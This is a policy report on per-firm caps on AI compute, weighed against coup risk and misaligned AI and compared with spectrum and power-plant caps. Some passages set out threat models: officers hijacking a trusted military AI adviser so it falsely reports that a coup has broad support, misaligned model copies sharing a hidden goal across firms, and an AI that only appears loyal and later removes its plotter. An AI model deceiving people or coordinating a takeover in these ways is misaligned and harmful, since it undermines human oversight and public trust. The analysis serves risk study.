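Forethought imagines a coup in which most military staff rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Advising two million people continuously would take about 100,000 H100s at 20 agents per chip, or 0.6% of the compute running at the end of 2025. A model ten times as large would take about 6%. A firm could therefore run an adviser that most of the army trusted and still comply with a 10% cap.

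Staying in power might take more compute than seizing it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually had to give up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. With enough AI, they could have replaced the people whose cooperation they needed. Suppose a country has 150 million workers and one AI agent works five times as many hours as a person, as Forethought assumes. Doing the mental part of their work would take 30 million agents. Running that many agents on a 100-billion-parameter model would require 1.5 million H100s, or 9% of the end-2025 total. A model ten times as large would require 15 million, nearly all of that total. A cap could hinder such a regime if the models have to be large, but only until the world's stock of chips has grown enough, and only if the new rulers kept obeying the cap.

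### What more compute buys

More compute lets a firm run more copies of a model, and with recent models it also improves the work. James Tillman explains why in an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* (November 2026). Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improved as they spent more compute on a task, but probably only up to the largest amounts they had used in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond those amounts, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

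To measure it, he takes the compute per task, *N*, below which 99% of training compute was spent. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which further spending stops helping. The slope, *p*, measures how well the gains hold up beyond *N*. If *f* is the curve that relates compute to performance below *N*, then performance at a larger amount *x* is:

*f*(*N*) + *p*[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*N*)]

A slope of 0 means no improvement beyond *N*, and a slope of 1 means gains continue at their earlier rate. Tillman believes the ceiling may be very high or absent in many cases, especially in fields like mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small improvements.

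Compute extrapolation strengthens the case for a cap, because a firm with more chips could solve problems that others cannot. But a cap would limit the number of such problems a firm can work on at once much more than their difficulty. Tillman's example of a very large effort is 10²⁴ FLOP on one task. A firm with 1.6 million H100e running at a fifth of their rated speed could use that much compute in 52 minutes. A firm with a tenth of that capacity would need just under nine hours. If the task were to find a flaw in the army's control software, the smaller firm could do it too. With more efficient models, it could also make up some of the difference in speed.

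### How many firms would have to act together?

If each firm may hold at most a share *s* of compute, it takes at least *n* firms to hold more than half of it, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which *ns* is greater than 0.5.

| Cap | Fewest firms with over half of compute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 30% | 2 |

Under a 10% cap, it would take at least six firms to hold more than half of AI capacity. Half is only a convenient benchmark, since a coup might succeed with much less.

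A loose cap may not improve on the present. At the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned about 55% of AI compute by Epoch AI's estimates. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts their share at over two-thirds. Three firms could still hold a majority under a 20% cap, so it would only guard against further concentration. A 10% cap would raise the minimum number of firms needed for a majority to six. Compute was less concentrated by use than by ownership, with the five largest labs using only about 38%. But if OpenAI and Anthropic come to use most of the world's compute by 2028, as Patel expects, even a 20% cap would raise the minimum from two to three.

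The arithmetic depends on firms acting independently. A conspiracy of six companies is harder to keep secret than one of two, because any of them might expose it. But many AI companies own parts of one another or depend on one another for chips and revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* cites a January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission on deals in which cloud companies provide computing in return for shares. Such deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. The table should count two firms as one if the same shareholder can direct both.

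Renting all its chips can also make a lab safer than owning its data centres, because the chips' owners could cut it off if it attempted a coup. Forethought favours keeping the stages of AI production in separate companies for a similar reason, to spread decisions among them.

Not all coordination between labs is dangerous. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint safety testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of US antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating. A regulator that treated all contact between capped firms as collusion would deter them further.

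The table also leaves out anyone the law does not cover. If a cap counts only chips in the United States, a firm at the limit could have more chips abroad. The largest gap is the government, which could build its own data centres. It could also rent a tenth of the country's compute from each of six companies, or take control of those chips under emergency powers. Either way, it would direct 60% of the country's compute without any company exceeding a 10% cap.

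This matters because heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but have been less successful against leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power, as in Venezuela and, more recently, Hungary. A legislature could set a separate limit on government compute, but the executive branch would normally have to enforce it against itself. Having several companies would still help a little, because a president would need more people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn the public.

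### Misaligned AI and shared failures

A misaligned AI, one with goals that its developers did not intend, might seize power without any human planning it. A per-firm cap would not limit the total number of copies of such a model, because several firms could run it. Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's compute to run its model, and four cloud companies each use 8% to run the same model for their customers. All five comply with a 10% cap, but the model runs on 42% of the world's compute. If the developer had published the model, any number of firms could run it. If the copies shared a hidden goal and worked together, dividing them between companies would offer little protection.

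Proposals aimed at dangerous AI itself therefore use rules other than per-firm caps. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They also restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on general AI capabilities. Companies can still run existing models. The regime does not depend on how many chips each company has.

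A cap might still help indirectly. Several developers of similar strength could use their models to check one another's, though this would work badly if similar training had given the models the same flaw. Preventing a coup could also prevent an AI takeover. Forethought points out that a plotter might rely on AI that only appears loyal, and the AI could then remove the plotter.

Correlated failures, in which many systems fail at once because they share a defect, are a separate danger. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that more competition among developers would keep the US industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and make the country more resilient to shocks. A cap would add this resilience only if the additional firms used different models and equipment. Ten firms with 10% of capacity each could all run the same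 model on the same chips. Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A flaw in an Nvidia chip or an interruption at TSMC would affect most firms, whatever their size.

### Would keeping more developers be dangerous?

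80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities among many parties, but notes that rules that keep several developers in business have risks too. The closest debate is about whether Western countries should do the opposite and merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It could have formal checks and balances, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these would hold once the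 project became very powerful.

Their argument applies only partly to caps, because they compare one project with several, whereas a cap might change the number from three to six. The first rival can already expose wrongdoing and sell a competing product, so a sixth project probably adds less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, a project on what courts should order if AI labs lose antitrust cases, takes no position on the best market structure.

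Several competing developers may neglect safety to stay ahead of one another. Each additional developer also adds another chance of a serious mistake. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of building an AI that escapes control. With two developers, the chance that at least one loses control of its AI is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and with five it is nearly 10%. Davidson and Hadshar reply that governments can regulate the race, and that companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and scrutinising one another's products. They concede that good regulation is hard to write in such a new field.

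The 2% is also unlikely to be the same for every developer, since one with fewer chips may take longer to build anything dangerous. A cap would not necessarily produce more developers, because companies that use chips to recommend videos might buy the ones a large lab had to give up. The cap would remove one reason to race, since a firm at its limit could not get ahead by buying more chips than its rivals. That firm might put more effort into efficiency instead, which is harder for regulators to observe.

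More developers would also give thieves more places to steal a model from. A single project could concentrate its spending on security and would probably get more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large one might have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Davidson and Hadshar think the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, though they say they are not security experts. If pooled compute gets one project to a dangerous level of ability sooner, it also has less time to secure its model before then.

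A cap might also shorten the top lab's lead, leaving it less time to spend on safety. Suppose the top lab has 40% of compute, the next has 10%, and every lab's compute triples each year. If ability depended only on compute, the second lab would be ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years behind, or about 15 months. A 20% cap would cut the gap to less than eight months, or to zero if the second lab also reached the cap. With a 15-month lead, the top lab could pause for a year to test a dangerous model. But it could just as well use that time to gain more power, and a company that worries little about misalignment may not pause at all. The case for a cap is that nobody should have to rely on the leader being both cautious and trustworthy, which it must be for a long lead to make the world safer.

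Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because a national cap does not bind them. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic argued that the United States should defend its compute advantage over China through tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models. A share cap need not reduce total American compute, but it would limit the largest American project, and China could respond by pooling its companies' chips. At the end of 2025, a cap on ownership at 10% of the world total would have allowed one firm 2 million H100e, while all Chinese companies together probably had between 1.3 and 2.6 million, including smuggled chips. The largest American firm could therefore have had less compute than a merged Chinese project. A 20% cap would have allowed it one and a half to three times the Chinese total.

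Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with Chinese labs and a cap on use would limit its growth, but the concern does not depend on its motives. Patel also argues that regulation slows American labs much more than it slows China's freely downloadable models.

American companies could still cooperate in an emergency under a cap. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a merged American project might provoke China to speed up or try harder to steal models. An agreement between countries would address the problem more directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers ways to keep any one state from getting too far ahead in AI. Limiting inputs such as compute would be relatively feasible, but limiting ability itself would require tests that nobody could cheat. Even if states had equal AI ability, power could still shift dangerously for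 other reasons.

Whether a cap reduces the total risk depends on how likely each catastrophe is. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 4% chance of a coup by an AI company and an 8% chance of takeover by misaligned AI. A cap that prevented a quarter of company coups would lower the total by one percentage point. If it also raised the chance of AI takeover from 8% to 9%, the total would stay the same.

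People who worry about both dangers often rank AI takeover first. Davidson considers it more important, although he told AXRP that additional work on coups is more valuable because fewer people are doing it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also puts AI takeover at the top of its list of problems. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their peers do, and say that a higher figure could reverse their preference for several projects. A higher figure could also reverse the case for a cap, which looks best to somebody who thinks AI companies are fairly likely to abuse their power and fairly unlikely to lose control of their models.

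### Capping only the compute that serves customers

A legislature could try to limit a firm's influence over the economy by capping only the compute it uses to serve customers. The firm could then move chips from serving customers to internal research, which might make it more likely that the firm alone has access to better models. Outsiders might not notice, because companies use models internally for months before releasing them.

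The finances of AI labs make such a shift plausible. Patel says that a megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10–15 million, presumably per year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Moving a megawatt from customers to research can therefore cost a lab up to $50 million in revenue. Once the lab reaches its limit on serving customers, an extra megawatt can no longer earn that revenue, so using it for research costs only the $10–15 million that the lab could save by not renting it.

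Suppose a lab uses 3 GW to serve customers and 2 GW for research, and a new law limits it to 2 GW for customers. If it keeps all its chips, its research compute rises by half. It would lose up to $50 billion a year, at Anthropic's best rate, in revenue that could have paid for research. But the remaining 2 GW of service would still earn up to $100 billion a year, more than the $50–75 billion cost of all 5 GW. A cap on all of a firm's compute would not create this incentive to move chips to research, because every chip would count towards the limit whatever its use.

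## What did spectrum caps do to competition and efficiency?

Much of the evidence on per-firm limits comes from radio spectrum, where regulators have used them since the 1990s. Limits on large firms helped newcomers win licences, and auction revenue often held up. But many newcomers failed or were bought by bigger companies, and it is unclear whether spreading spectrum more evenly made customers better off. Economists judge these rules by revenue, prices and subscriptions, so their work can't show whether a cap reduced any company's political power.

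### Why spectrum is the usual comparison

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that carry calls and data between phones and masts. Two operators that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so governments issue exclusive licences, each for a band of frequencies in one area. A wider band, measured in megahertz (MHz), can carry more traffic. Every mobile operator needs spectrum, and nobody can make more of it.

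The US government once awarded spectrum licences through hearings or lotteries, but it now auctions them, as many other countries do. One argument for auctions, described by Hazlett and Munoz (2010), is that they give licences directly to the most productive firms. This works if the firm that would make the best use of a licence also bids the most. But a large operator may bid for a licence's foreclosure value, which is what the operator gains by keeping rivals from using the licence. Cloud companies and AI labs could have the same motive for buying chips.

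*Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011) notes that an operator short of spectrum can provide the same service with more masts and more advanced technology. A cap on MHz therefore limits an operator's capacity only loosely. A cap on chips would also limit an AI firm's effective capacity only loosely, because good engineering can get more out of the same chips.

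The main difference between spectrum and AI chips is how quickly supply can grow. Regulators can free up spectrum by moving its existing users to other frequencies, but that takes years, whereas the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A firm that buys every mobile licence in a city can keep rivals out for as long as it holds them, but one that buys most of this year's chips has to buy most of next year's larger supply too, or its rivals will catch up. It should therefore be harder to keep rivals out by buying up chips, except when manufacturers have already sold everything they can make.

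Spectrum is also easier to cap than compute. The government issues every spectrum licence, so it can write a limit into the auction rules and block any transfer that would breach it, but American companies don't need a licence to buy Nvidia chips for domestic use. Because each spectrum licence covers one area, a regulator can also cap holdings city by city. A cap on compute would have to apply to the whole country or the world, since a data centre in Texas can serve customers in Maine.

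### The US cap and its replacement

In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped each firm's holdings at 45 MHz of the main mobile bands in any area (Federal Register, 1999). If a new licence's area only partly overlapped the area where a firm already had cellular service, the FCC counted the firm's holdings in both areas together when at least 10% of the people in the new area lived in the overlap.

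The FCC was about to auction 120 MHz for Personal Communications Services (PCS), then a new kind of mobile service. The established cellular operators already had 25 MHz each, and the largest new blocks were 30 MHz. Buying one would have taken an operator to 55 MHz, so the cap stopped it from buying those blocks in its home area, though it could still buy them in neighbouring areas. The two cellular licences and the new PCS blocks added up to 170 MHz in each area, which the cap required at least four firms to share.

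BellSouth, a regional telephone company, challenged the cap and lost in a federal appeals court in January 1999, as Gregson (1999) reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Spectrum Cap*. Later that year the FCC kept the 45 MHz cap for most areas but relaxed it for rural areas and for passive institutional investors, according to the FCC's *Common carrier services*. The cap was already restricting large carriers. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at 45 MHz in several markets.

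In November 2001 the FCC voted 3–1 to raise the cap to 55 MHz at once and abolish it on 1 January 2003. In its announcement, the FCC described the change as a move from an inflexible rule to case-by-case review.

That review uses a "spectrum screen". If a deal would take a firm past the screen in an area, the FCC looks more closely at competition there but may still approve the deal. *Empirical Studies of the Market for Broadband Personal Communications Service Spectrum* (Kavalar, 2014) dates the first screen to 2004, when the FCC set it at 70 MHz while reviewing Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless. The FCC raised it to 95 MHz in 2007. Each figure was about a third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service. The US thus replaced an absolute cap with a supervision threshold, and Jensen's 5% figure for compute would be the same kind of threshold.

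The FCC returned to stricter limits for the incentive auction of 2016–17, in which television broadcasters gave up frequencies below 1 gigahertz (GHz) for mobile operators to buy. Signals at these frequencies travel far and pass through walls well. The Department of Justice had recommended limiting how much Verizon and AT&T could acquire, and the FCC reserved part of the spectrum for carriers that held little spectrum below 1 GHz.

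Balto and Singer (2013), in *Getting Spectrum Policy Right*, argued that the FCC should first ask what would happen to smaller carriers without low-frequency spectrum. They thought a limit made sense only if going without it would raise those carriers' costs or worsen their service enough to let larger carriers raise prices above competitive levels. A similar test for AI would be whether rival labs with fewer chips would be too weak to constrain the largest lab.

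### When the highest bidder is not the best user

Suppose an incumbent and a new entrant bid for one block of spectrum. The incumbent would gain 60 from using the block and another 50 from denying it to the entrant, because it could keep charging its customers high prices. The entrant would gain 80 from using it. The incumbent wins because it is willing to pay up to 110, while the entrant drops out at 80, so the block produces 60 instead of the 80 it would have produced with the entrant.

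The other 50 is mostly money that customers would have saved if the entrant had forced prices down, so it is no gain to the country. If a cap keeps the incumbent from buying the block, the entrant wins it instead, and the value from using the block rises by 20.

If the incumbent would gain 90 from using the block, it is willing to pay up to 140 and again wins at about 80. This time it would also get the most value from using the block, so a cap that stopped it from winning would reduce that value by 10.

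| | Incumbent's use value is 60 | Incumbent's use value is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the incumbent would pay | 110 | 140 |
| Most the entrant would pay | 80 | 80 |
| Value from use without a cap | 60 | 90 |
| Value from use with a cap | 80 | 80 |
| Effect of the cap | +20 | −10 |

The cap might be worthwhile even in the second case. For instance, if the entrant's lower prices let more people afford a phone, those people could gain more than 10 in total, and neither firm's profits would include that gain.

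With these numbers, an auction without a cap gives the spectrum to the worse user only if the incumbent's own use value is between 30 and 80. The entrant wins if that value is below 30, and the incumbent is the better user if it is above 80. The regulator can't tell from the auction which case it is facing, because the bidding stops at about 80 whether the incumbent's use value is 60 or 90. It would need other evidence of how well each firm would use the spectrum.

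Cramton and colleagues use a more general model to show that the problem gets worse as the incumbent grows. Let π(1) be the profit per licence when one firm has the whole market, and π(2) the profit per licence when there are two. An incumbent that already has *M* licences will pay up to

(*M* + 1)π(1) − *M*π(2) = π(2) + (*M* + 1)[π(1) − π(2)]

for one more, while an entrant will pay only π(2). If π(1) is 10 and π(2) is 6, an incumbent with one licence will pay up to 14 and an incumbent with four will pay up to 26, but the entrant never offers more than 6. The incumbent's extra willingness to pay comes from protecting all the licences it has, not from using the new one well. This supports limits that apply mainly to the largest holders. The model assumes, however, that all firms are equally efficient. If the incumbent can add spectrum to its network at much lower cost than an entrant could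 build a new one, keeping it out may be a mistake.

It is hard to establish whether large operators bought spectrum to block rivals. According to *Spectrum Policy and the Evolution of the Wireless Internet* (2022), the economists Faulhaber, Hahn and Singer found no evidence that big US carriers were hoarding unused spectrum, and offered pro-competitive reasons for them to want more. But Kavalar pointed out in 2014 that nobody had comprehensive data on how much licensed spectrum was in use, so a lack of evidence was only a weak reason to rule out hoarding. An incumbent can also shut out rivals without hoarding, as in the example above, where it uses the block but less well than the entrant would. A regulator that looked only for idle chips could miss an AI firm that shut out rivals in this way.

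### Effects on auction revenue

Whether barring the richest bidders reduces government revenue depends on who is left to bid. In the basic model from Cramton and colleagues, many entrants compete for the licence, so the price is π(2) with or without the incumbent. If taking part in the auction costs even a little, entrants who expect to lose stay away, and the incumbent gets the licence for the minimum price. Reserving the licence for entrants then brings them in and raises revenue. A cap is more likely to reduce revenue when only one entrant is interested, because that entrant has nobody to bid against.

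Several European countries capped what each firm could buy in their auctions of third-generation (3G) mobile licences. Switzerland offered four licences and had four incumbents. Potential newcomers formed alliances with the incumbents before the bidding, and prices were extremely low. Germany and Austria used similar auction designs, and six firms won licences in each country, but only Germany raised a lot of money. These results suggest that timing and rules against collusion can affect revenue as much as the cap itself.

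In 2008 Canada auctioned 105 MHz of spectrum and set aside 40 MHz of it for firms with less than 10% of the national market. This kept Bell, Telus and Rogers, which together had 94% of the market, from bidding on the set-aside spectrum. *Efficiency or Competition?* (Hyndman and Parmeter, 2011) reports that the auction raised about C$4.25 billion, nearly three times the C$1.5 billion expected.

A report for Telus by Dippon, *Regulatory Policy Goals and Spectrum Auction Design*, also found that revenue exceeded predictions by an average of 138%. Dippon argued that the set-aside had distorted the auction by creating opportunities for arbitrage. Telus had a clear interest in that conclusion. Cramton and colleagues add that the set-aside left the three incumbents with only two large blocks and one small one in each area, so they had to compete for those blocks.

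Revenue was high, but an open auction might have raised even more. Hyndman and Parmeter estimated how the set-aside affected the total value of the licences to the firms that won them. They assumed that no two winners could have increased their combined value by exchanging licences, and used the licences each firm won to infer how much bidders valued covering more people, holding more spectrum and having licences in neighbouring areas. They then calculated what all the licences would have been worth if the three incumbents had won everything, which they considered the most likely result of an open auction. The total was 6.7% to 11.1% higher than under the actual allocation, a difference of up to about C$471 million.

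This estimate is causal only if the model is right, and it measures value to the bidders, which includes the extra profit a firm makes when it faces less competition. In three versions of the model, about a quarter of the gain from letting a single firm win everything came from weaker competition, which is a loss to customers. Hyndman and Parmeter did not estimate how much customers gained from the set-aside, but they note that a price cut of C$1 a month on each of Canada's 18.6 million phones would make up for the lost value in about two years.

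Newer methods could help a regulator predict such effects before an auction. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph et al., 2025) modelled Canada's 2023 auction by assuming that, in each round, a bidder chooses the set of licences that is best for it at current prices. The model came close to the actual division of licences and underestimated revenue by 6–10%. The paper then used the model to test discounts for firms that promise to build in more places, which would have extended broadband to another 3.3 million people. It did not test a cap, but a regulator could adapt the method to do so.

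### Effects on prices and network quality

The total amount of spectrum may matter more to customers than who holds it. A 2009 study of 28 developed economies by Hazlett and Muñoz found that consumers did better where governments had released more spectrum to mobile operators (summarised in Woroch 2020, *Spectrum Concentration and Performance of the U.S. Wireless Industry*). Cramton and colleagues conclude that releasing more spectrum, and sooner, is probably the most important thing a government can do for competition. If the same holds for AI, caps would harm customers most when they slow the growth of total compute.

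Evidence on concentration and prices is less consistent. In some versions of their analysis, Hazlett and Muñoz found that prices fell as the mobile market became more concentrated, then rose once concentration passed a level above the average country's. Faulhaber, Hahn and Singer found no statistical relationship between concentration and monthly bills. Genakos and colleagues, who studied OECD countries from 2002 to 2014, found that more concentrated markets had higher prices and more investment per operator. (Woroch describes their price result as the opposite.) All three studies compare markets with different degrees of concentration, and none isolates the effect of a spectrum cap.

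Woroch measured the concentration of spectrum holdings in almost 700 local US markets in 2012–13 using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The share of adults with a mobile subscription rose with concentration up to a score of 2,614 and then fell. About 98% of the markets were below that peak. Near the average score, a market that scored 100 points higher had a subscription share slightly under one percentage point higher.

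Network quality may explain the pattern. Where large carriers held more spectrum, they tended to have faster, more reliable networks and better 4G coverage, which attracted more subscribers. *The Balance of Market Power and Efficiency* reports that subscriptions similarly rise and then fall as mobile markets become more concentrated, and that carriers that invest more in spectrum and 4G gain market share.

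Woroch says his main regressions do not establish cause and effect. For example, a place that is expensive to serve might have both fewer spectrum holders and worse service. He looked for variation in spectrum holdings that was unrelated to demand, without much success. The pattern remained when he used another method to adjust for measured differences between markets.

His results also provide little evidence about very concentrated markets. A market with slightly fewer than four equal firms would score 2,614, and only 15 of the 697 markets scored higher. Woroch used subscriptions because US carriers charge roughly the same prices everywhere. If carriers faced less competition nationally and raised prices in every city at once, his comparison between cities would not detect it.

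Still, his results are evidence against some common arguments for spectrum limits. Concentration in frequencies below 1 GHz had no statistically significant effect on subscriptions, even in rural areas, where those frequencies should matter most. That weakens the case for the reserve in the incentive auction. Markets with more concentrated spectrum holdings were only slightly more likely to have subscribers concentrated in a few carriers, so spreading licences more evenly would not necessarily make the mobile market less concentrated.

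For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give a score of about 2,200 if the five leading AI labs' compute is treated as its own market. That would not be too concentrated by Woroch's measure. But his measure is how many people choose to buy a service, and a lab could have many satisfied customers and still have enough AI capacity to threaten a government.

### Did the new entrants last?

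The best-known American attempt to bring in small firms went badly. The FCC restricted one 30 MHz block of PCS spectrum, the C block, to firms with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million, and let them pay over ten years. They bid a total of about $10 billion, about three-quarters of which came from the top four bidders. The top three went bankrupt, and the fourth failed to make its down payment.

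NextWave, the largest of them, fought the FCC over its licences until the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 2003, and later sold the ones it kept to Verizon for $3 billion. Cramton and colleagues estimate that the public went without most of this spectrum for almost ten years. Easy credit caused much of the problem, so a cap without easy credit would not necessarily fail in the same way.

Other small firms built networks and then sold them. Kavalar tracked who held each PCS licence over time and found that small firms consistently built early and then sold immediately. Every licence required its holder to build a network by a deadline. Large companies had no reason to finish early, but a small firm that did could gain the right to sell its licence to a large company. Of the findings here, this comes closest to being causal, because the two groups faced different incentives under the same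 construction rules. It explains why firms resold their licences but doesn't show how the sales affected customers.

Kavalar concludes that the FCC should regulate resale rather than restrict who can bid. A compute cap could avoid the problem of resale by limiting what a firm holds at any time, whether it bought its chips from Nvidia or from a small company reselling them. The original 45 MHz cap limited spectrum holdings in the same way. Cramton and colleagues consider it a success, though they do not estimate what would have happened without it.

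In Europe, some entrants lasted much longer than others. The UK had four incumbents and guaranteed a fifth operator by offering five 3G licences, limiting each bidder to one and reserving one for a newcomer. The reserved licence went to what became Three, which competed for about two decades before merging with Vodafone. Germany and Austria each had six licence holders after their auctions, but only four survived in each country. Cramton and colleagues suggest that economies of scale can undo a regulator's efforts to create more competitors.

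Ofcom, the UK regulator, used caps again in its 2018 and 2021 auctions. By then the UK had four network operators, and Ofcom mainly wanted to keep their spectrum holdings from becoming too unequal. Those auctions therefore provide little evidence about whether caps bring in new firms.

Canada's set-aside produced competition, at least for a time. By the end of 2010, Wind Mobile, Mobilicity and Public Mobile were offering service in several cities, and Vidéotron had opened its own network in Quebec. Hyndman and Parmeter cite a newspaper report that new firms might win as many as a third of new subscribers that quarter. The government had barred the new firms from reselling their reserved spectrum to the big three for a set period, but Telus later bought Public Mobile and Rogers bought Mobilicity. Wind was sold to Shaw, a cable company, and then to Vidéotron, which still competes with the big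 three.

### The screen after the EchoStar sales

The latest American attempt to establish a fourth national operator has also ended. In 2019 Dish, now part of EchoStar, committed to building a nationwide 5G network under the settlement that cleared T-Mobile's merger with Sprint. SpaceX, which wanted spectrum for its satellite service, told the FCC that Dish barely used its licences. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke them, and Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) reports that he essentially forced EchoStar to sell spectrum.

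In May 2026 the FCC approved EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T and SpaceX, worth $42.6 billion according to Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026). AT&T paid $23 billion for about 50 MHz nationwide. DISH Wireless and other EchoStar subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on 30 June (FCC 2026). A federal judge has since released Dish from its commitment to build and run the network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

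Customers may get faster service from the sale as well as less choice. *FCC Clears EchoStar Spectrum Sales to AT&T and SpaceX*, from Converge Digest, reports that AT&T had already started using leased EchoStar frequencies at nearly 23,000 sites, with download speeds rising by up to 80%. This shows how much spare spectrum can help a company that already has masts, but we can't tell from it how customers would have fared if a successful fourth operator had used the same frequencies and competed on price.

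The FCC kept the spectrum screen through these deals. In the AT&T case, the FCC (2026) applied the screen and then an "enhanced factor review", which gives extra scrutiny to holdings of especially useful frequencies, such as those below 1 GHz. It also waived a separate, temporary limit on holdings around 3.45 GHz. In another order, the FCC (2026) let T-Mobile exchange licences with the investment firm Grain after finding that neither company's holdings would trigger the screen or the enhanced review.

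A screen at about a third lets three national operators hold nearly all the spectrum between them without closer review. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile are now the only national operators, though SpaceX is buying more spectrum. Neenan (2026) reported on 2 December in *AT&T to FCC* that AT&T had asked the regulator to look closely at a spectrum deal between SpaceX and Grain.

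## What happened when shares of power plants and fishing quota were limited?

Limits on the largest electricity companies brought in new owners, but in the best-studied case prices stayed high for years. Power plants resemble AI chips more than spectrum does, because companies can build more of them and an hour of unused capacity is lost for good. The evidence on cost is better for fisheries. Economists have used the price of fishing rights to measure the effect of ownership rules, although they have not isolated the effect of a share limit.

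### How a large generator raises prices

Grid operators usually call on the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones until supply meets demand. In many markets, the last plant they call on sets the price that every generator receives. A large company can therefore gain by keeping some of its plants out of the market, which forces the operator to use a more expensive one.

Suppose a company has 10 GW of plants that cost £20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. If they all run, the market price is £25 and the company makes £50,000 an hour. If it withholds 2 GW, the price rises to £35 and it makes £120,000 an hour from the other 8 GW. A company with only 2 GW would gain nothing by withholding it, because it would have no output left to sell at the higher price.

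In general, withholding *q* from a total capacity of *Q* pays if

(*Q* − *q*)Δ > *q*(*p* − *c*)

where *p* is the original price, *c* is the running cost and Δ is the rise in price. With the figures above, withholding 2 GW pays for any company with more than 3 GW. A cap on size can remove the incentive without anyone having to prove that a company withheld output on purpose.

Withholding is hard to prove, partly because the company doesn't have to switch anything off. It can offer the plant's power at a price so high that the operator seldom uses it. The law firm note *Conversion into law of the so called Energy Bills Decree* (2026) calls this economic withholding and defines it as bidding above marginal production cost despite having capacity available.

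Fixed-price contracts weaken the incentive to withhold output. If the company in the example had already sold 8 GW of its output at a fixed price, withholding the other 2 GW would cost it £10,000 an hour and earn it nothing. Evans and Green (2003) note in *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?* that a generator with contracts for all its expected output will offer that output at marginal cost. A regulator who looked only at shares of capacity would miss that two companies of the same size can have different incentives to withhold.

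Withholding works well in electricity because customers barely cut their use when the price rises. *NETA and Electricity Prices* (Green, 2004) modelled the British market with demand curves in which a 10% price rise reduced consumption by about 2%. Buyers of computing are probably more flexible, since they can delay some jobs or use a smaller model.

A cap also does less when capacity is scarce. A company becomes indispensable once demand exceeds the combined capacity of its rivals. A company with half of all capacity is indispensable whenever demand is above 50% of the total, and one with 20% whenever demand is above 80%. If every AI chip were busy, even a cloud company with 5% of them could raise its prices without losing customers to rivals, who would have no spare chips to offer.

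### England and Wales

In 1990 the British government split up the state-owned generating company for England and Wales. National Power got about half of the capacity and PowerGen about 30%, while almost all the rest went to Nuclear Electric, which stayed in state ownership. The government had made National Power so large because it hoped the company could absorb the risks of nuclear power. The government later withdrew the reactors from the sale, when it was too late to redesign the other companies.

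Generators sold their power through a compulsory market called the Pool, which set a price every half hour. By July 1993 the industry's regulator had concluded that prices were higher than the generators' costs justified. In February 1994 he agreed not to refer National Power and PowerGen to the competition authority for at least two years. In return they promised to dispose of 6 GW of plants and keep prices below a set level for two years.

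National Power leased 4 GW of its plants to Eastern Electricity, and PowerGen leased it another 2 GW, so the first round of disposals created one large new competitor rather than several small ones. Eastern also agreed to pay £6 for every MWh the plants generated, which raised its running costs and so its bids. A firm that had to give up AI chips could similarly lease them for a fee on each hour of use. The new operator would then have to charge its customers more, and the old owner would still profit from the chips.

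In the late 1990s the two companies each gave up another 4 GW in return for permission to buy electricity retailers. They later sold more plants voluntarily. According to Evans and Green, the concentration of capacity fell from about 1,600 to 800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index between 1997–98 and 2001–02. Even the earlier figure was below the roughly 2,200 for the five leading AI labs' compute at the end of 2025.

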